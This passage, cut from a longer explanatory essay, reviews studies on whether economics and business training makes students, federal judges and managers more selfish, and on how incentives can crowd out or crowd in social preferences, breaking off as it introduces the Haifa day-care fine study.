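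Amherst may also not be a fair test. *Does studying economics make you selfish?* (Sex, Drugs and Economics, 2023) argues that its economics department is well known for unorthodox views, so it may attract students who would not be swayed by talk of utility maximization, and its lecturers may teach even a conventional textbook differently. The contrast between the game theorist and the Maoist in the 1993 study suggests that lecturers could matter, if that result is sound. The Chinese evidence weakens the objection because it comes from quite different departments. Girardi and colleagues also note that the main effect may come in the introductory course, which their students had already taken, or that one semester may be too short for an effect to appear.

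### One lesson on a computer screen

Ifcher and Zarghamee found a large effect with much less teaching. In 2016 they invited first- and second-year students at Santa Clara University in California to an hour-long experiment, and 276 took part. The students played the ultimatum game, the dictator game, a four-person public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma, in random order, and did not learn the results. They then read one of three short lessons, which the computer assigned at random, and played all the games again:

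- The self-interest lesson, which the researchers call "normative", explained how people should make decisions in such games. It said that economists assume "that all individuals are self-interested" and try to maximize their payments, and it worked out what this implies for the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma.
- A "positive" lesson reported how people actually play. For example, proposers at one university had offered about 45 percent of their money on average.
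- The control lesson described how economists design games and write them down, with no advice and no data on behaviour.

The table compares the self-interest lesson, which 87 students read, with the control lesson, which 100 read. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | Self-interest lesson | Control lesson | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum offer, out of $20 | $8.76 → $4.70 | $8.37 → $7.76 | −$3.45 (0.58) |
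| Lowest ultimatum offer accepted | $4.37 → $2.65 | $4.69 → $4.01 | −$1.19 (0.49) |
| Dictator's gift, out of $20 | $4.89 → $3.10 | $5.07 → $4.72 | −$1.43 (0.50) |
| Defection in the prisoner's dilemma | 59% → 82% | 63% → 74% | +12 points (6) |
| Public goods contribution, out of $20 | $6.99 → $5.99 | $6.83 → $6.45 | −$0.62 (0.58) |

(Some responders' answers did not imply a single lowest offer, so the second row does not subtract exactly.)

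Students who read the self-interest lesson cut their ultimatum offers by 46 percent, against 7 percent in the control group. The selfish prediction was an offer of $1, the smallest the rules allowed. Relative to the control group, these students moved about 44 percent of the way toward it, a big shift by Lowe's standard. Their gifts in the dictator game fell by 36 percent, against 7 percent in the control group. The effect on the prisoner's dilemma was borderline, though clearer among students who had understood the rules, and the effect on the public goods game could easily be due to chance. The positive lesson did not make students noticeably more selfish.

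Lower ultimatum offers left responders worse off without making the proposers any richer. The proposers had learned in the lesson that a responder does best to accept any offer, but this was a poor guide to how people behave. Responders kept rejecting low offers, and the share of offers accepted fell from 82 to 66 percent. After the lesson, proposers earned $9.46 on average, compared with $9.73 in the control group. Their responders earned $3.64, half of the $7.27 that responders in the control group earned.

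Changed expectations can explain some of this, but not the dictators' smaller gifts, since a dictator doesn't have to predict anyone's reaction. The explicit lesson in self-interest reduced what dictators gave, whereas Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues had found that the name of a game made no difference to it.

### Whether the students were only following instructions

People in experiments sometimes do what they think the researcher wants, a problem known as experimenter demand. This is a serious worry here because the self-interest lesson gave students the selfish solution to two games, under the heading "How to play games such as those you just played", and the researchers then asked them to play those games again.

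As a precaution, Ifcher and Zarghamee had students read the lessons on their own screens, with no lecturer explaining them, and collect their pay in envelopes marked only with a number. The positive lesson had the same heading as the self-interest lesson, so the heading alone did not make people selfish. But we can learn little from this comparison about whether students were trying to please the researchers. A student who wanted to please them after reading that people offer about 45 percent would have offered about $9, close to what students were offering anyway.

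The dictator game is a better check because no lesson mentioned it. Students who gave less could not have been copying a worked answer, and had to apply the idea of self-interest from two games to a third. But an obedient student could do that too, since it is easy to work out that a dictator who wants the largest payment keeps everything. It is less obvious how to apply the lesson in the public goods game, which has four players, and the effect there was small. The results would therefore look much the same whether the students had changed their values or were just doing an exercise as well as they could.

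Using real money normally protects against experimenter demand, since participants have to give up money to please the researcher. But in this experiment, a dictator who followed the lesson exactly kept all $20 and could also feel that an economist approved.

Ifcher and Zarghamee reply that lecturers have authority too, so students in an ordinary course face what they call "instructor demand effects". That is a fair defence of the experiment as a model of a classroom. But if students act selfishly because an instructor seems to want it, the effect may appear only when the instructor, or someone like him, is watching or marking.

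### Studies of whole degrees

A single semester at Amherst may understate any effect of a full degree, because students spend years on it, mostly among others who chose the same subject. The best evidence of a lasting training effect comes from Sundemo and Löfgren's *Do business and economics studies erode prosocial values?* (2025). They followed more than 900 people, including three successive cohorts of a bachelor's programme in business and economics. The business and economics students became less prosocial over time than comparable students. Younger students changed more than older ones, and the effect differed between majors such as accounting, finance and economics.

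An earlier version of the study, *Isolating Nature from Nurture* (2022), mentions that the school had spent many years working ethics and sustainability into its teaching, yet the students became less prosocial.

Sundemo and Löfgren had over four times as many participants as Girardi and colleagues and much more time for an effect to appear. However, the decline they report is in values and attitudes. More prosocial students did donate more in a dictator game with a charity, but a student whose score drops won't necessarily give less. Here too, students may have become more willing to admit to selfishness.

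The change may come from classmates, internships or career plans rather than the lectures. ESSEC Knowledge's *Does going to business school turn you more selfish?* describes research in which economics students who took a broad range of classes alongside people from other disciplines did not become more self-interested or more interested in power. The researchers attribute this to the variety of views the students met, and they consider classmates a critical influence on values. If they are right, changing who students take classes with may affect their values more than adding an ethics module.

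Petersen and colleagues measured behaviour, using data collected in Berlin in 2010. Their 218 participants studied business administration or social work, and were either in their first week or at least two and a half years into the course. They played a dictator game, a second version in which the dictator could also take money from the other player, and four "common pool" games. In the common pool games, a first player with €15 passed some of it to the student, who decided how much to pass on to a third person.

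After adjusting for age and gender, the researchers compared each group with first-term social work students:

| Share given to the other person | First-term business | Final-term business |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | −10.7 points | −17.7 points |
| Dictator game with taking | −3.1 points | −10.0 points |
| Common pool game, first player passed on €5 | −3.2 points | −15.4 points |
| Common pool game, first player passed on €12 | −8.7 points | −11.0 points |

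Social work students gave about the same amount at the start and end of their course. Petersen and colleagues conclude that selection and training contribute about equally to the business students' selfishness. The gap between new and advanced business students was widest after the first player had kept €10 of the €15, so the advanced students may have learned to be mean only to people who are mean to them. On tests of broader values, students showed no clear difference between the start and end of either degree.

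But the first-term and final-term students were different people. Generous students may have dropped out of business administration, or the earlier intake may have been more selfish from the start. The published margins of error also look much too small. The reported standard error is 1.3 percentage points for the difference between first-term business and social work students in the share who gave nothing in the dictator game. A simple calculation, with 60 students in one group and 47 in the other, gives about 6.5. The researchers grouped their data by how they had recruited people, a method that tends to understate uncertainty when there are only a handful of groups, as there were here. On the simpler calculation, chance could explain the difference between new and advanced business students in the share who gave nothing in the ordinary dictator game, but it probably doesn't explain the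 difference in the €5 common pool game.

In Poland, Dzionek-Kozłowska and colleagues surveyed 530 second-year students in seven subjects and published the results in December 2025. The economics students had just completed 140 hours of mainstream economics. Law students had taken 45 hours, and students of biology, journalism and mathematics had taken none. The students estimated how likely they and other people were to behave honestly in six situations, such as finding a wallet or using an unattended campus shop.

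Economics students were never significantly more cynical than the others, and they gave the highest or second-highest estimate of honesty in eight of the twelve comparisons. Students who had taken more hours of economics gave slightly higher estimates, though the largest correlation was only 0.16. These results count against the idea that a first course in Homo economicus makes students expect the worst of people, but they don't rule it out, because the researchers questioned each student only once. The economics students could have started out more trusting and lost some of that trust. An earlier public goods experiment by Dzionek-Kozłowska and Neneman makes that less likely. In that experiment, economics students behaved differently from others, but second-years behaved no differently from first-years, and students with better exam marks contributed no less.

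The Polish students underestimated strangers' honesty, whatever subject they studied. On average, they thought a passer-by had a 50 percent chance of returning a lost wallet and put their own chance at 86 percent. In an international experiment with deliberately lost wallets, which Dzionek-Kozłowska and colleagues cite for comparison, people in Poland returned about 70 to 76 percent of those containing money. Miller and Ratner would have expected the students' underestimate, which suggests that students can form a low opinion of other people without studying economics.

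### Why a lesson can work at once and a semester leave no trace

One lesson at Santa Clara nearly halved ultimatum offers within the hour, while a whole semester at Amherst had no measurable effect. Putting the effects on the same scale removes some of the contradiction. Dictators' gifts at Santa Clara had a standard deviation of about $4.60 before the lesson, so the lesson's $1.43 effect on them was about 0.3 standard deviations. Girardi and colleagues could only just have ruled out an effect of that size at Amherst. They would very likely have detected one as large as the lesson's effect on ultimatum offers, about 0.9 standard deviations, but they did not use the ultimatum game.

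Timing probably explains the rest. A lesson just before a game can change what students think they are supposed to do in it. In 2006 Ariel Rubinstein asked students to imagine running a company that would make the most profit by dismissing about half its workers. Economics students were more likely than others to choose the maximum profit. But when the choice was presented as a formula instead of a table, students of every subject were more likely to maximize profit and most of the difference between subjects disappeared, as Dzionek-Kozłowska and colleagues recount. The formula had this effect without any economics lesson. It looks like a problem with a right answer, and so does a game when students have just read a page on how to solve it.

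The students at Santa Clara who had already taken economics fit this explanation fairly well. Before the lesson, these 100 students offered $8.37 in the ultimatum game, and the rest offered $8.42. Yet the self-interest lesson affected students with a background in economics or game theory at least as much as beginners. It cut their offers by $4.65, compared with $3.48 for beginners. They had presumably met this reasoning before but did not use it until someone reminded them. The 72 students who had studied game theory are an exception, because they offered only $7.04 even before the lesson. The teaching may have had a lasting effect, or people who make lower offers may be more likely to choose game theory.

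Girardi and colleagues suggest that the effects of a brief exposure may be temporary. They also wonder whether a longer course reverses these effects, because students learn that trade depends on keeping promises and respecting other people's property. Montesquieu and Adam Smith thought that markets made people more honest. The idea that a longer course reverses the effects has less support. If it were right, a course that spends time on fairness and reciprocity should leave students more generous than a conventional one, but at Amherst the content made no difference.

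Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by giving students the self-interest lesson, waiting a month, and then having somebody with no connection to the lesson run the games. Ifcher and Zarghamee list how long the effect lasts as their first question for future research. If the effect depends on constant reminders, it may fade in students soon after the exam but persist in people whose jobs regularly require them to maximize a payoff.

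## What economics training does to judges and managers

Ifcher and Zarghamee's students gave away a few dollars less after a lesson in self-interest. Judges and chief executives make decisions that matter much more, and economics training could change those decisions without making anyone more selfish. A judge on a fixed salary gains nothing by imposing a longer sentence. But a course that describes criminals as weighing gains against penalties may persuade her that her usual sentences are too short. Her own motives would be the same, but she would be assuming self-interest in other people.

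### Two weeks of economics for federal judges

Almost half of US federal judges took an economics course at the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges between 1976 and 1999. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) compares the judges' work before and after they attended, and the 2024 manuscript gives the evidence in detail.

The legal scholar Henry Manne founded the institute with money from large corporations and conservative foundations. It put judges and their families up at a beachside hotel, but classes sometimes ran from nine in the morning until ten at night. Conservatives taught the more pointed material, although the list of teachers looked balanced because Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson both lectured. George Priest, a regular lecturer, remarked that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous".

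Law and economics, the school of thought behind the course, evaluates legal rules by their costs and benefits. Its theory of crime assumes that offenders are self-interested. Suppose a thief stands to gain $1,000 and the police catch one thief in ten. On this theory, only a penalty worse than losing $10,000 will deter him. If the police catch one in twenty, the penalty has to be worse than losing $20,000. Harsher penalties can therefore make up for weak policing. Scholars in this school also distrusted regulators, warning that regulations could backfire and that regulators could end up serving the industries they supervised.

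Judges who disliked the lecturers' politics could still find the method persuasive. Robert Carter, a district judge who called himself a social progressive, thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy". Yet he said he had learned that "social good comes at a price", and that he now weighed that price against the gain. This changed how he decided cases, but nothing in this suggests that he cared less about other people.

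### Why the admission rules matter

Judges who were already turning against regulation might have been the ones who signed up, but the admission rules limited any such selection effect. Manne invited every federal judge and admitted applicants in the order they applied, partly to avoid the charge that donors were choosing which judges to target. From 1977 until the late 1980s, more judges applied than the course could hold and late applicants had to wait for a later session, so the year a judge attended depended partly on their place in the queue.

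Republican appointees were somewhat more likely to attend at some point, but the appointing party did not predict when a judge went. Older judges tended to go earlier.

Ash and colleagues built their comparison on this difference in timing. In simplified form, they estimated

Y = judge + court-year + γ·Post + u

where Y is a decision or a measure of an opinion's language, "judge" is that judge's usual tendency, and "court-year" is the tendency of the same court in the same year. Post is 0 before the judge attends and 1 afterwards, so γ is the effect of the course, and u is chance variation. Courts mostly assign cases to judges at random, so trained judges should not have been getting different cases from their colleagues.

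The main comparison leaves out judges who never attended the course, because their decisions were already following a different trend. Its control group consists of judges who attended earlier or later, so it can measure only short-run effects. It also can't show how the course would have affected judges who didn't want to go.

### More economics, fewer wins for regulators, more prison

The study covers about 200,000 cases in the circuit courts, which hear appeals, and about a million criminal sentences in the district courts, which hold trials. The main estimates use only the cases that judges decided within about six years of attending.

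| Outcome | Change after attending | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of opinions to economics vocabulary | +0.36 standard deviations | 0.13 |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | +15.7 points | 6.7 |
| Convicted defendants sent to prison | +6.1 points | 2.8 |
| The same, for non-drug crimes | +8.0 points | 3.3 |
| The same, for drug crimes | +4.7 points | 5.2 |

Ash and colleagues measured vocabulary with software that places words close together if they occur in similar contexts. They calculated how close each opinion came to terms such as "externality", "transaction costs" and "deterrence". Trained judges' language moved closer to these terms, but they used no more statistical language than before, so they seem to have learned the concepts of economics but not its methods for testing them. The effect was strongest before 1987, when these ideas were still new to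 most lawyers, and it was close to zero over judges' whole careers.

The effect on votes against regulators lasted longer but is harder to interpret. In the basic comparison, judges had already begun to vote against the agencies more often in the years before they attended. Several reasonable adjustments removed this earlier trend but not the effect. Ash and colleagues still accept that some judges may have attended because their views were already shifting. The result also depends on weighting each judge's year equally, however many cases it contained. When they weighted every case equally instead, the short-run effect disappeared.

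The size of the estimate is also puzzling. According to the manuscript's summary statistics, judges overall voted against these agencies 87 percent of the time. A judge who started at that rate could not rise by 16 points, so either the effect comes from judges who started well below it, or the estimate is too high. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because there is still an effect of about 10 points when judges who never attended are included in the comparison.

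The result for prison also holds under that change of comparison, and it does not depend on how cases are weighted. Prison sentences also became about 20 percent longer, though this estimate just misses significance at the usual 5 percent level. The course did not concentrate on criminal law, and its ideas could have led judges to use prison less rather than more, since prison is expensive and prisoners produce little. The estimated effect was 3.4 points weaker for drug crimes than for other crimes, but the standard error is about 6, so the difference could easily be chance. Ash and colleagues suggest that the effect was weaker because Friedman and others at the course favoured legalizing drugs.

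### What disappeared between the drafts

Early versions of the study made a much bigger claim, that economics spread from trained judges to colleagues who had never taken the course. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2017) reported that judges exposed to trained colleagues used more economics language in later opinions. Three judges hear each appeal, and chance largely decides who sits with whom. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2022), an unchanged reissue of a March 2019 draft, reported that if an untrained judge had sat with a trained one in her previous case, her next opinion contained slightly more economics terms. Opinions written before she sat with a trained judge showed no such increase, as expected if the trained judge was the cause.

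Later tests did not support this result, which would have been strong evidence for the last link in a complete case, in which a change in some people spreads to others. For the 2024 manuscript, Ash and colleagues tested whether judges used more economics language as more of their colleagues took the course, and found "little evidence of spillovers". They also looked for effects among judges who sat on the same panel and found none. Even in 2019, the estimate for the previous case was significant only at the 10 percent level.

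Several other results changed or dropped out:

| Claim | March 2019 draft | 2024 manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up about 10 points | Up about 16 points |
| Chance of prison | Up about 4 points | Up about 6 points |
| Votes against the tax authority | Up about 10 points | Not among the main results |
| Longer sentences once judges gained more discretion in 2005 | Yes | Main analysis ends in 2003 |
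| Course's share of the rise in conservative rulings | 28–42% | 10% |
| Spread of economics language to colleagues | "Extensive" | "Little evidence" |

Even the 10 percent is uncertain, because it rests on an estimated shift of 5 points with a standard error of 7. Ash, Chen and Naidu also listed laxer antitrust enforcement among their findings in the February 2022 version, but in the later manuscript they describe those estimates as mostly noisy and null. In one analysis in the 2019 draft, the effects on sentencing were largest for drug crimes, but by 2024 they were smallest for those crimes.

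The abstract of the published article still reports that, after the training, judges used more economics language, ruled against regulators more often and imposed harsher sentences. These three findings are more reliable than those it leaves out.

### Managers with business degrees

Business schools reach far more decision-makers than Manne did. The share of US public-company workers whose chief executive had a business degree rose from 35 percent in 1989 to 55 percent in 2016. In *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025) studied what happens to employees when a manager with a business degree takes over.

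The study covers about 1,300 US public companies and 2,366 Danish firms that appointed a chief executive with a business degree for the first time. It compares them with firms that never had one, allowing for industry, region and size. The figures for pay and for labour's share, the part of a firm's value added that goes to workers, are for five years after the appointment.

| | United States | Denmark |
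|---|---|---|
| Earnings per worker | −6.2% | −2.6% |
| Earnings of workers who stayed | −8.4% | −2.7% |
| Labour's share of value added | −5 points | −3.4 points |
| Return on assets | +1.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Sales, employment and investment | No clear change | No clear change |

Few of these workers had their pay cut. Their wages usually rose more slowly than those at comparable firms. The US figure for labour's share is less direct than the others. The census data record sales, not value added, so Acemoglu and colleagues converted the figure from a 1.7-point fall in wages as a share of sales.

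Firms sold and invested no more under business managers than before, so higher productivity does not appear to have offset the lower wage growth. The extra profit went largely to shareholders, through dividends and share buybacks. Business managers themselves earned 2.5 percent more than other managers in the US and 9.7 percent more in Denmark.

Acemoglu and colleagues traced part of the mechanism by studying exporters. If German demand for a product rises, Danish firms that already sell it in Germany earn more through no merit of their own. When such a windfall raised value added per worker by 10 percent, wages rose by 1.7 percent under other managers but didn't rise under business managers. Neither kind of manager cut wages after a fall in demand, so the difference between them lies in whether they share windfalls with workers.

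### Whether the manager caused the fall

A struggling firm might hire a business graduate in order to hold down wages. Acemoglu and colleagues used several designs to deal with this:

- Before the appointment, pay and sales at these firms were following the same trend as at the comparison firms.
- Some appointments followed the retirement or death of the previous chief executive, which a firm does not time to suit its wage policy. In these cases worker earnings fell by 3 percent in Denmark and 5.2 percent in the US.
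- When a US chief executive retired, boards with more outside directors who held business degrees were much more likely to choose a business graduate. Acemoglu and colleagues used this to isolate appointments that depended on who happened to be on the board, and again found lower pay. Wages at firms with such boards had not been falling behind before the retirement.
- Replacing one manager without a business degree by another had no similar effect, so a change of leader alone does not explain the result.

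The design based on boards is the cleverest, but a board full of business graduates might choose a business-trained successor because it wants slower wage growth. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that this choice would still presume business managers are better at slowing wage growth, which is a fair defence of their main result. Together, the designs make a good case that appointing a business graduate lowers wage growth.

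People who are reluctant to share profits with workers may be more likely to study business in the first place, so these findings don't show that business school made them reluctant. To test whether it did, Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2022) used the influence of role models on Danish students' choice of degree, and concluded that the education itself was responsible. The 2025 version leaves that analysis out, and a companion paper on the question is planned. Sundemo and Löfgren found that business and economics students became less prosocial, which makes a training effect plausible, but they did not study managers.

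Two other results suggest that what business schools teach influences managers. In Denmark, earnings per worker fell by 3.6 percent under managers who took their business degrees after 1980, but by only 1.1 percent under earlier graduates. The doctrine that firms exist to enrich shareholders had become more common in business schools by the time the later group studied. In the US, the annual reports of firms with new managers who had business degrees put more emphasis on shareholder value and cost-cutting. Those reports presumably reflect the managers' priorities, though managers may also be writing what investors like to read.

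Danish managers with economics degrees had no similar effect on wages, which counts against the idea that learning about Homo economicus is enough to make managers hold down wages. The doctrine of shareholder value is a claim about what managers ought to do, not just a description of how people behave. In a famous 1970 article on the subject, Friedman declared that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits. A manager who believes this can hold down wages out of a sense of duty.

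### What happened to the defendants and workers

Both studies show people acting on a model. The judges' course taught the model, and their language and decisions then moved towards it, which is good evidence that training changed how they thought. The evidence that training caused the managers' behaviour is weaker. The judges did not clearly become more selfish, since most of their decisions brought them no benefit. However, district judges appointed by Republicans did seem more likely to win promotion after attending, so ambition may have played some part. Managers gained a little more from their decisions, though most of the profit went to other people.

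The claim that assuming selfishness creates it also applies to the people judges and managers make decisions about, but neither study has direct evidence on whether those people become more selfish. Ash and colleagues' data on defendants stop at sentencing, so they don't show whether crime fell. Even a fall would show only that people respond to penalties, which unselfish people may do as readily as selfish ones.

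There is slightly more evidence about workers. After a business manager took over in the US, the share of workers leaving rose by 4.4 percentage points, and in both countries high earners were the most likely to leave. Selfish workers would leave when their pay fell behind, but so might loyal workers who thought the firm had stopped treating people fairly. Output per worker did not fall, so there is no sign that the remaining workers made less effort, although Acemoglu and colleagues point out that better management could have hidden some loss of cooperation.

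The new policies tended to last. When Danish firms went back to managers without business degrees, pay did not recover, and US firms that did the same kept emphasizing shareholders in their annual reports. But firms that switched back were often in decline, so they may have had little to share with workers. Either way, these findings concern firms' policies, which can persist for years without changing what workers care about.

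### Ghoshal's loop and Williamson's reply

The management scholar Sumantra Ghoshal described how the workers could change too. Acemoglu and colleagues cite his 2005 article, *Bad Management Theories Are Destroying Good Management Practices*, among accounts of what business schools teach. Ghoshal focused on two theories. Agency theory assumes that managers will serve themselves at the owners' expense unless owners monitor them or tie their pay to the share price. Transaction-cost theory, which the economist Oliver Williamson developed, explains firms partly as a defence against opportunism, meaning self-interest pursued by deceit. Firms offer this defence because an employer can supervise an employee more closely than one company can supervise another.

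Ghoshal and Peter Moran had argued in 1996 that this defence can produce the opportunism it guards against. A manager who expects cheating introduces controls. Employees take the controls as a sign of distrust, lose some of their goodwill and start to behave well only when someone is watching. The manager sees this and adds more controls.

Monitoring can also stop the manager from discovering that he was wrong. Suppose he thinks a new employee is equally likely to be honest or a cheat. Without checks, an honest employee files accurate expenses every month, and a cheat does so half the time. After three accurate months, the chance that the employee is honest rises from 50 percent to about 89 percent. With strict checks, both kinds file accurately every month, so the manager learns nothing from three accurate months and his estimate stays at 50 percent. He may even credit the checks for the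 good behaviour. This is Merton's "reign of error" on a small scale, and it can happen even if the checks don't harm anyone's motives.

Williamson replied that his theory does not need everyone to be a cheat, only some people to be opportunistic some of the time and hard to identify in advance. A far-sighted firm would also consider any damage its controls do to goodwill, and well-chosen safeguards can make people more willing to cooperate because they have less to fear from one another. This is a good answer to the complaint that the theory insults most employees, but a weaker defence of what managers do with the theory, since they may remember that some people cheat and forget that controls can damage goodwill.

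Williamson and Ghoshal differ mainly over how large that damage is. Imagine a bank with 100 cashiers, one of whom will steal £50,000 a year unless the bank spends £10,000 on checks. The checks save £40,000 even though 99 of the cashiers are honest, so distrusting everyone a little can make sense, as Williamson argues. But if the checks also cost the bank more than about £400 a year per honest cashier in lost effort and goodwill, Ghoshal is right and the bank would do better to put up with the thief. Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure monitoring, but in Denmark the share of workers at each level of the hierarchy stayed the same under business managers, so there is no sign that they brought in more supervisors.

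## How incentives built for selfish people change motives

Ghoshal and Williamson disagreed about how much goodwill an employer loses by treating honest employees as possible cheats. The Boston Fire Department may have lost a great deal of goodwill in December 2001, when it replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a fifteen-day limit and docked the pay of firemen who exceeded it. Ten times as many firemen called in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before. The commissioner responded by cancelling their holiday bonuses, and the following year they claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432.

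Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, suggest that many firemen were angry and gave up an ethic of working even when injured or unwell. But firemen who had never counted their sick days may simply have begun to see fifteen as an allowance. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes also survey fifty experiments, which can better distinguish between such explanations.

### A subsidy that backfires until it is large enough

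Economists who design taxes, subsidies and fines usually assume that an incentive gives people a new reason to act without changing their other reasons. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call this assumption separability. If it holds, a designer does little harm by treating everyone as selfish, as the old maxim about designing rules for knaves recommends. She will underestimate how much generous people contribute but correctly predict how much an extra dollar changes their behaviour.

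Separability fails if people's social preferences react to an incentive's mere presence, to its size, or to both. In a simple version of Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's model, a person who receives a subsidy s contributes

a = φ + s + λ(1 + C + M·s)

Here φ is what she would contribute for her own benefit, and λ is the strength of her social preferences, which in this model include duty, pleasure in helping, and concern for what others get. C is the effect of having any subsidy at all, and M is the effect of each extra dollar. Without a subsidy she contributes φ + λ. Under separability, C and M are both zero.

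Suppose a woman picks up litter in her local park for 12 hours a month, 2 of them to keep her own walks pleasant and 10 because she thinks she ought to. The council then offers to pay volunteers by the hour. Let C be −0.5, so that any payment at all halves her sense of duty, and let M be −0.02, so that each dollar reduces it by another 2 percent.

| Payment per hour | Hours worked by a selfish neighbour | Her hours under separability | Her hours if both effects operate |
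|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| $5 | 7 | 17 | 11 |
| $10 | 12 | 22 | 15 |

At $5 an hour, the council pays her for 11 hours of work when it used to get 12 for free. She works more than she did as a volunteer only if the payment is above $6.25 an hour. At $10, her hours rise from 12 to 15, so the scheme looks like a success, but she would have worked 22 if separability held. Economists call this weakening of social preferences "crowding out". Bowles and Polanía-Reyes warn that researchers often miss it because they check only whether an incentive had some effect in the intended direction.

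The selfish neighbour responds as the textbook predicts, since he has no sense of duty to lose. The model therefore implies that crowding out is largest among the most public-spirited people. Three experiments in the survey measured people's social preferences separately, and all three found this pattern.

Irlenbusch and Ruchala (2008) measured both effects with 192 German students in a version of the public goods game. In some groups the highest contributor won a bonus. A selfish player would have contributed 25 units without a bonus, 30 with a low one and 50 with a high one. The students contributed an average of 37, 38 and 53 units. Their contributions rose, but the amount that self-interest couldn't explain fell from 12 units to 8 and then to 3, and the 3-unit difference could have been due to chance.

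From these figures, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes calculate that the mere presence of a bonus reduced the students' voluntary contributions by 21 percent, and that each further unit of bonus had about a quarter less effect than it should have. The 21 percent is a rough estimate because it comes from extending a straight line through two points to a bonus near zero. The shrinkage from 12 to 3 doesn't depend on that line.

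### Four ways to crowd out social preferences

People may learn something bad about a boss or business partner from the incentives he chooses. Fehr and Rockenbach (2003) tested this with 238 German students in a trust game, in which an investor sent money to a trustee and the experimenters tripled it. Investors also named the amount they wanted back, and some could threaten a fine if they got less. Trustees who faced this threat returned less for the same transfer. They returned more if the investor could have threatened a fine but chose not to. Only a third of the investors who could threaten a fine chose not to, and they earned 50 percent more than those who did. That comparison may exaggerate the harm done by threats, because investors chose whether to make them, and those who didn't may have been more generous to begin with.

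An incentive can also suggest to people that they are in a business setting, where moral concerns don't apply. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call this moral disengagement. In fifteen societies, ranging from Amazonian hunter-gatherers to workers in Accra, a team of anthropologists and economists ran the ordinary dictator game and then a version in which an onlooker could pay to fine a stingy dictator. The possibility of a fine gives a selfish dictator more reason to give, but dictators gave significantly more in only two of the societies and significantly less in four. In Accra they gave 30 percent less, even though onlookers fined 41 percent of them.

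In the ordinary game, Christians and Muslims gave 23 percent more than people without a world religion. When an onlooker could impose a fine, this difference shrank to 7 percent of its former size. People who had been thinking about their religious duty seem to have started thinking about money. However, everyone played the ordinary game first and the version with fines last, so practice or fatigue may explain some of the change.

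Some people dislike being controlled, whatever they think of the person controlling them. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) had 804 Swiss students play employers and employees. The employer could impose a minimum level of production, and the employee then chose how much to produce, at his own expense. Employees produced less when the employer imposed a minimum, whereas selfish employees would have produced exactly the minimum with one and nothing without one. Employers who set a low minimum earned half as much as those who left the choice to the employee, and those who set a moderate one earned a third less.

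This is close to the loop that Ghoshal described. The employers who imposed a minimum expected less of their employees, and more than half of those employees then did as little as they could, which seemed to prove the employers right. Most employees said afterwards that they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust, so bad news and loss of autonomy probably both contributed. An experiment with children under two separates these causes better, because children that young are unlikely to take a reward as an insult. They readily helped an adult get something out of reach, but helped 40 percent less after receiving toys as rewards.

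All these effects might disappear along with the incentive. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes give the example of eating more pasta in Italy than they did in Bogotá or Santa Fe. They won't know whether they have acquired a taste for it or are just following local custom until they go home. In their fourth mechanism, people who live with incentives slowly learn new preferences that last after the incentives are removed.

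Hwang and Bowles describe how this could happen. Suppose that 60 people in a village of 100 help to maintain the well out of public spirit. Once the village starts to pay helpers, onlookers think that some of them are in it for the money, and guess that only 45 people are public-spirited. People tend to adopt attitudes they believe most others hold, so this tendency now works against public spirit instead of favouring it. The payment also makes helping more attractive, so public spirit may still gain overall, but by less than the village expected. As in the earlier example of 100 players who all expected defection, the problem is that people misjudge one another.

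The best laboratory evidence for lasting change is indirect. Falkinger and colleagues (2000) gave Swiss students an incentive in a public goods game and then withdrew it. Afterwards these students contributed 26 percent less than students who had never had the incentive. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes acknowledge that something other than new preferences could explain this large difference. They also acknowledge that no experiment had tested the mechanism Hwang and Bowles propose. A laboratory session lasts a few hours at most, while people acquire most of their values over years.

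### When incentives strengthen social preferences

About 31 percent of the studies in the survey found crowding in, where an incentive strengthens social preferences. Cardenas (2004) asked 265 rural Colombians to play a game about a shared resource, much like the forests and fisheries they lived from. Without a fine, they took 44 percent less than selfish players would have. With a small fine for taking too much, they took 55 percent less than selfish players would have under the same fine. Raising the fine made almost no further difference, so the fine seems to have worked by reminding players what the group needed, and hardly at all by making it expensive to take too much.

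The fine may not explain all of the improvement, because Cardenas announced the best level of extraction for the group at the same time. But in an earlier experiment that he ran with Stranlund and Willis, 112 people from forest villages faced a fine with a low chance of inspection and became more selfish.

It also matters who imposes the penalty. Mild penalties hardly changed contributions when Tyran and Feld (2006) imposed them on Swiss students in a public goods game, but compliance was much better when the students voted for the same penalties themselves. The vote may have stirred their consciences, as Bowles and Polanía-Reyes suggest, but a conditional cooperator would also take a vote in favour as a sign that the others were going to contribute.

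Penalties from other players often raise contributions even when the people punished lose no money. In experiments with American and French students and with Zimbabwean villagers, people contributed more after others had expressed disapproval. A purely selfish player would have ignored the disapproval, so shame is a likely explanation. But shame depends on people believing they deserved the rebuke. Among sixteen groups of students around the world, players in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation were more likely to punish those who had contributed a lot. People punished for their generosity tend to contribute less afterwards.

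Fines can also protect goodwill by reassuring people that others won't exploit them. In a Colombian experiment with 128 villagers, groups cooperated well at first whether they faced a fine or had rejected one the experimenters proposed. Cooperation stayed high only where a fine was in force, and a low fine was enough. Where villagers had rejected the fine, cooperation slowly broke down, probably because people who had cooperated grew angry with those who hadn't and could respond only by withdrawing their own cooperation.

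### The day-care centres in Haifa

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes a well-known case of an incentive that backfired. The study followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon. If parents were late, a teacher had to wait with the child, and the contract with parents didn't mention any consequence for lateness.

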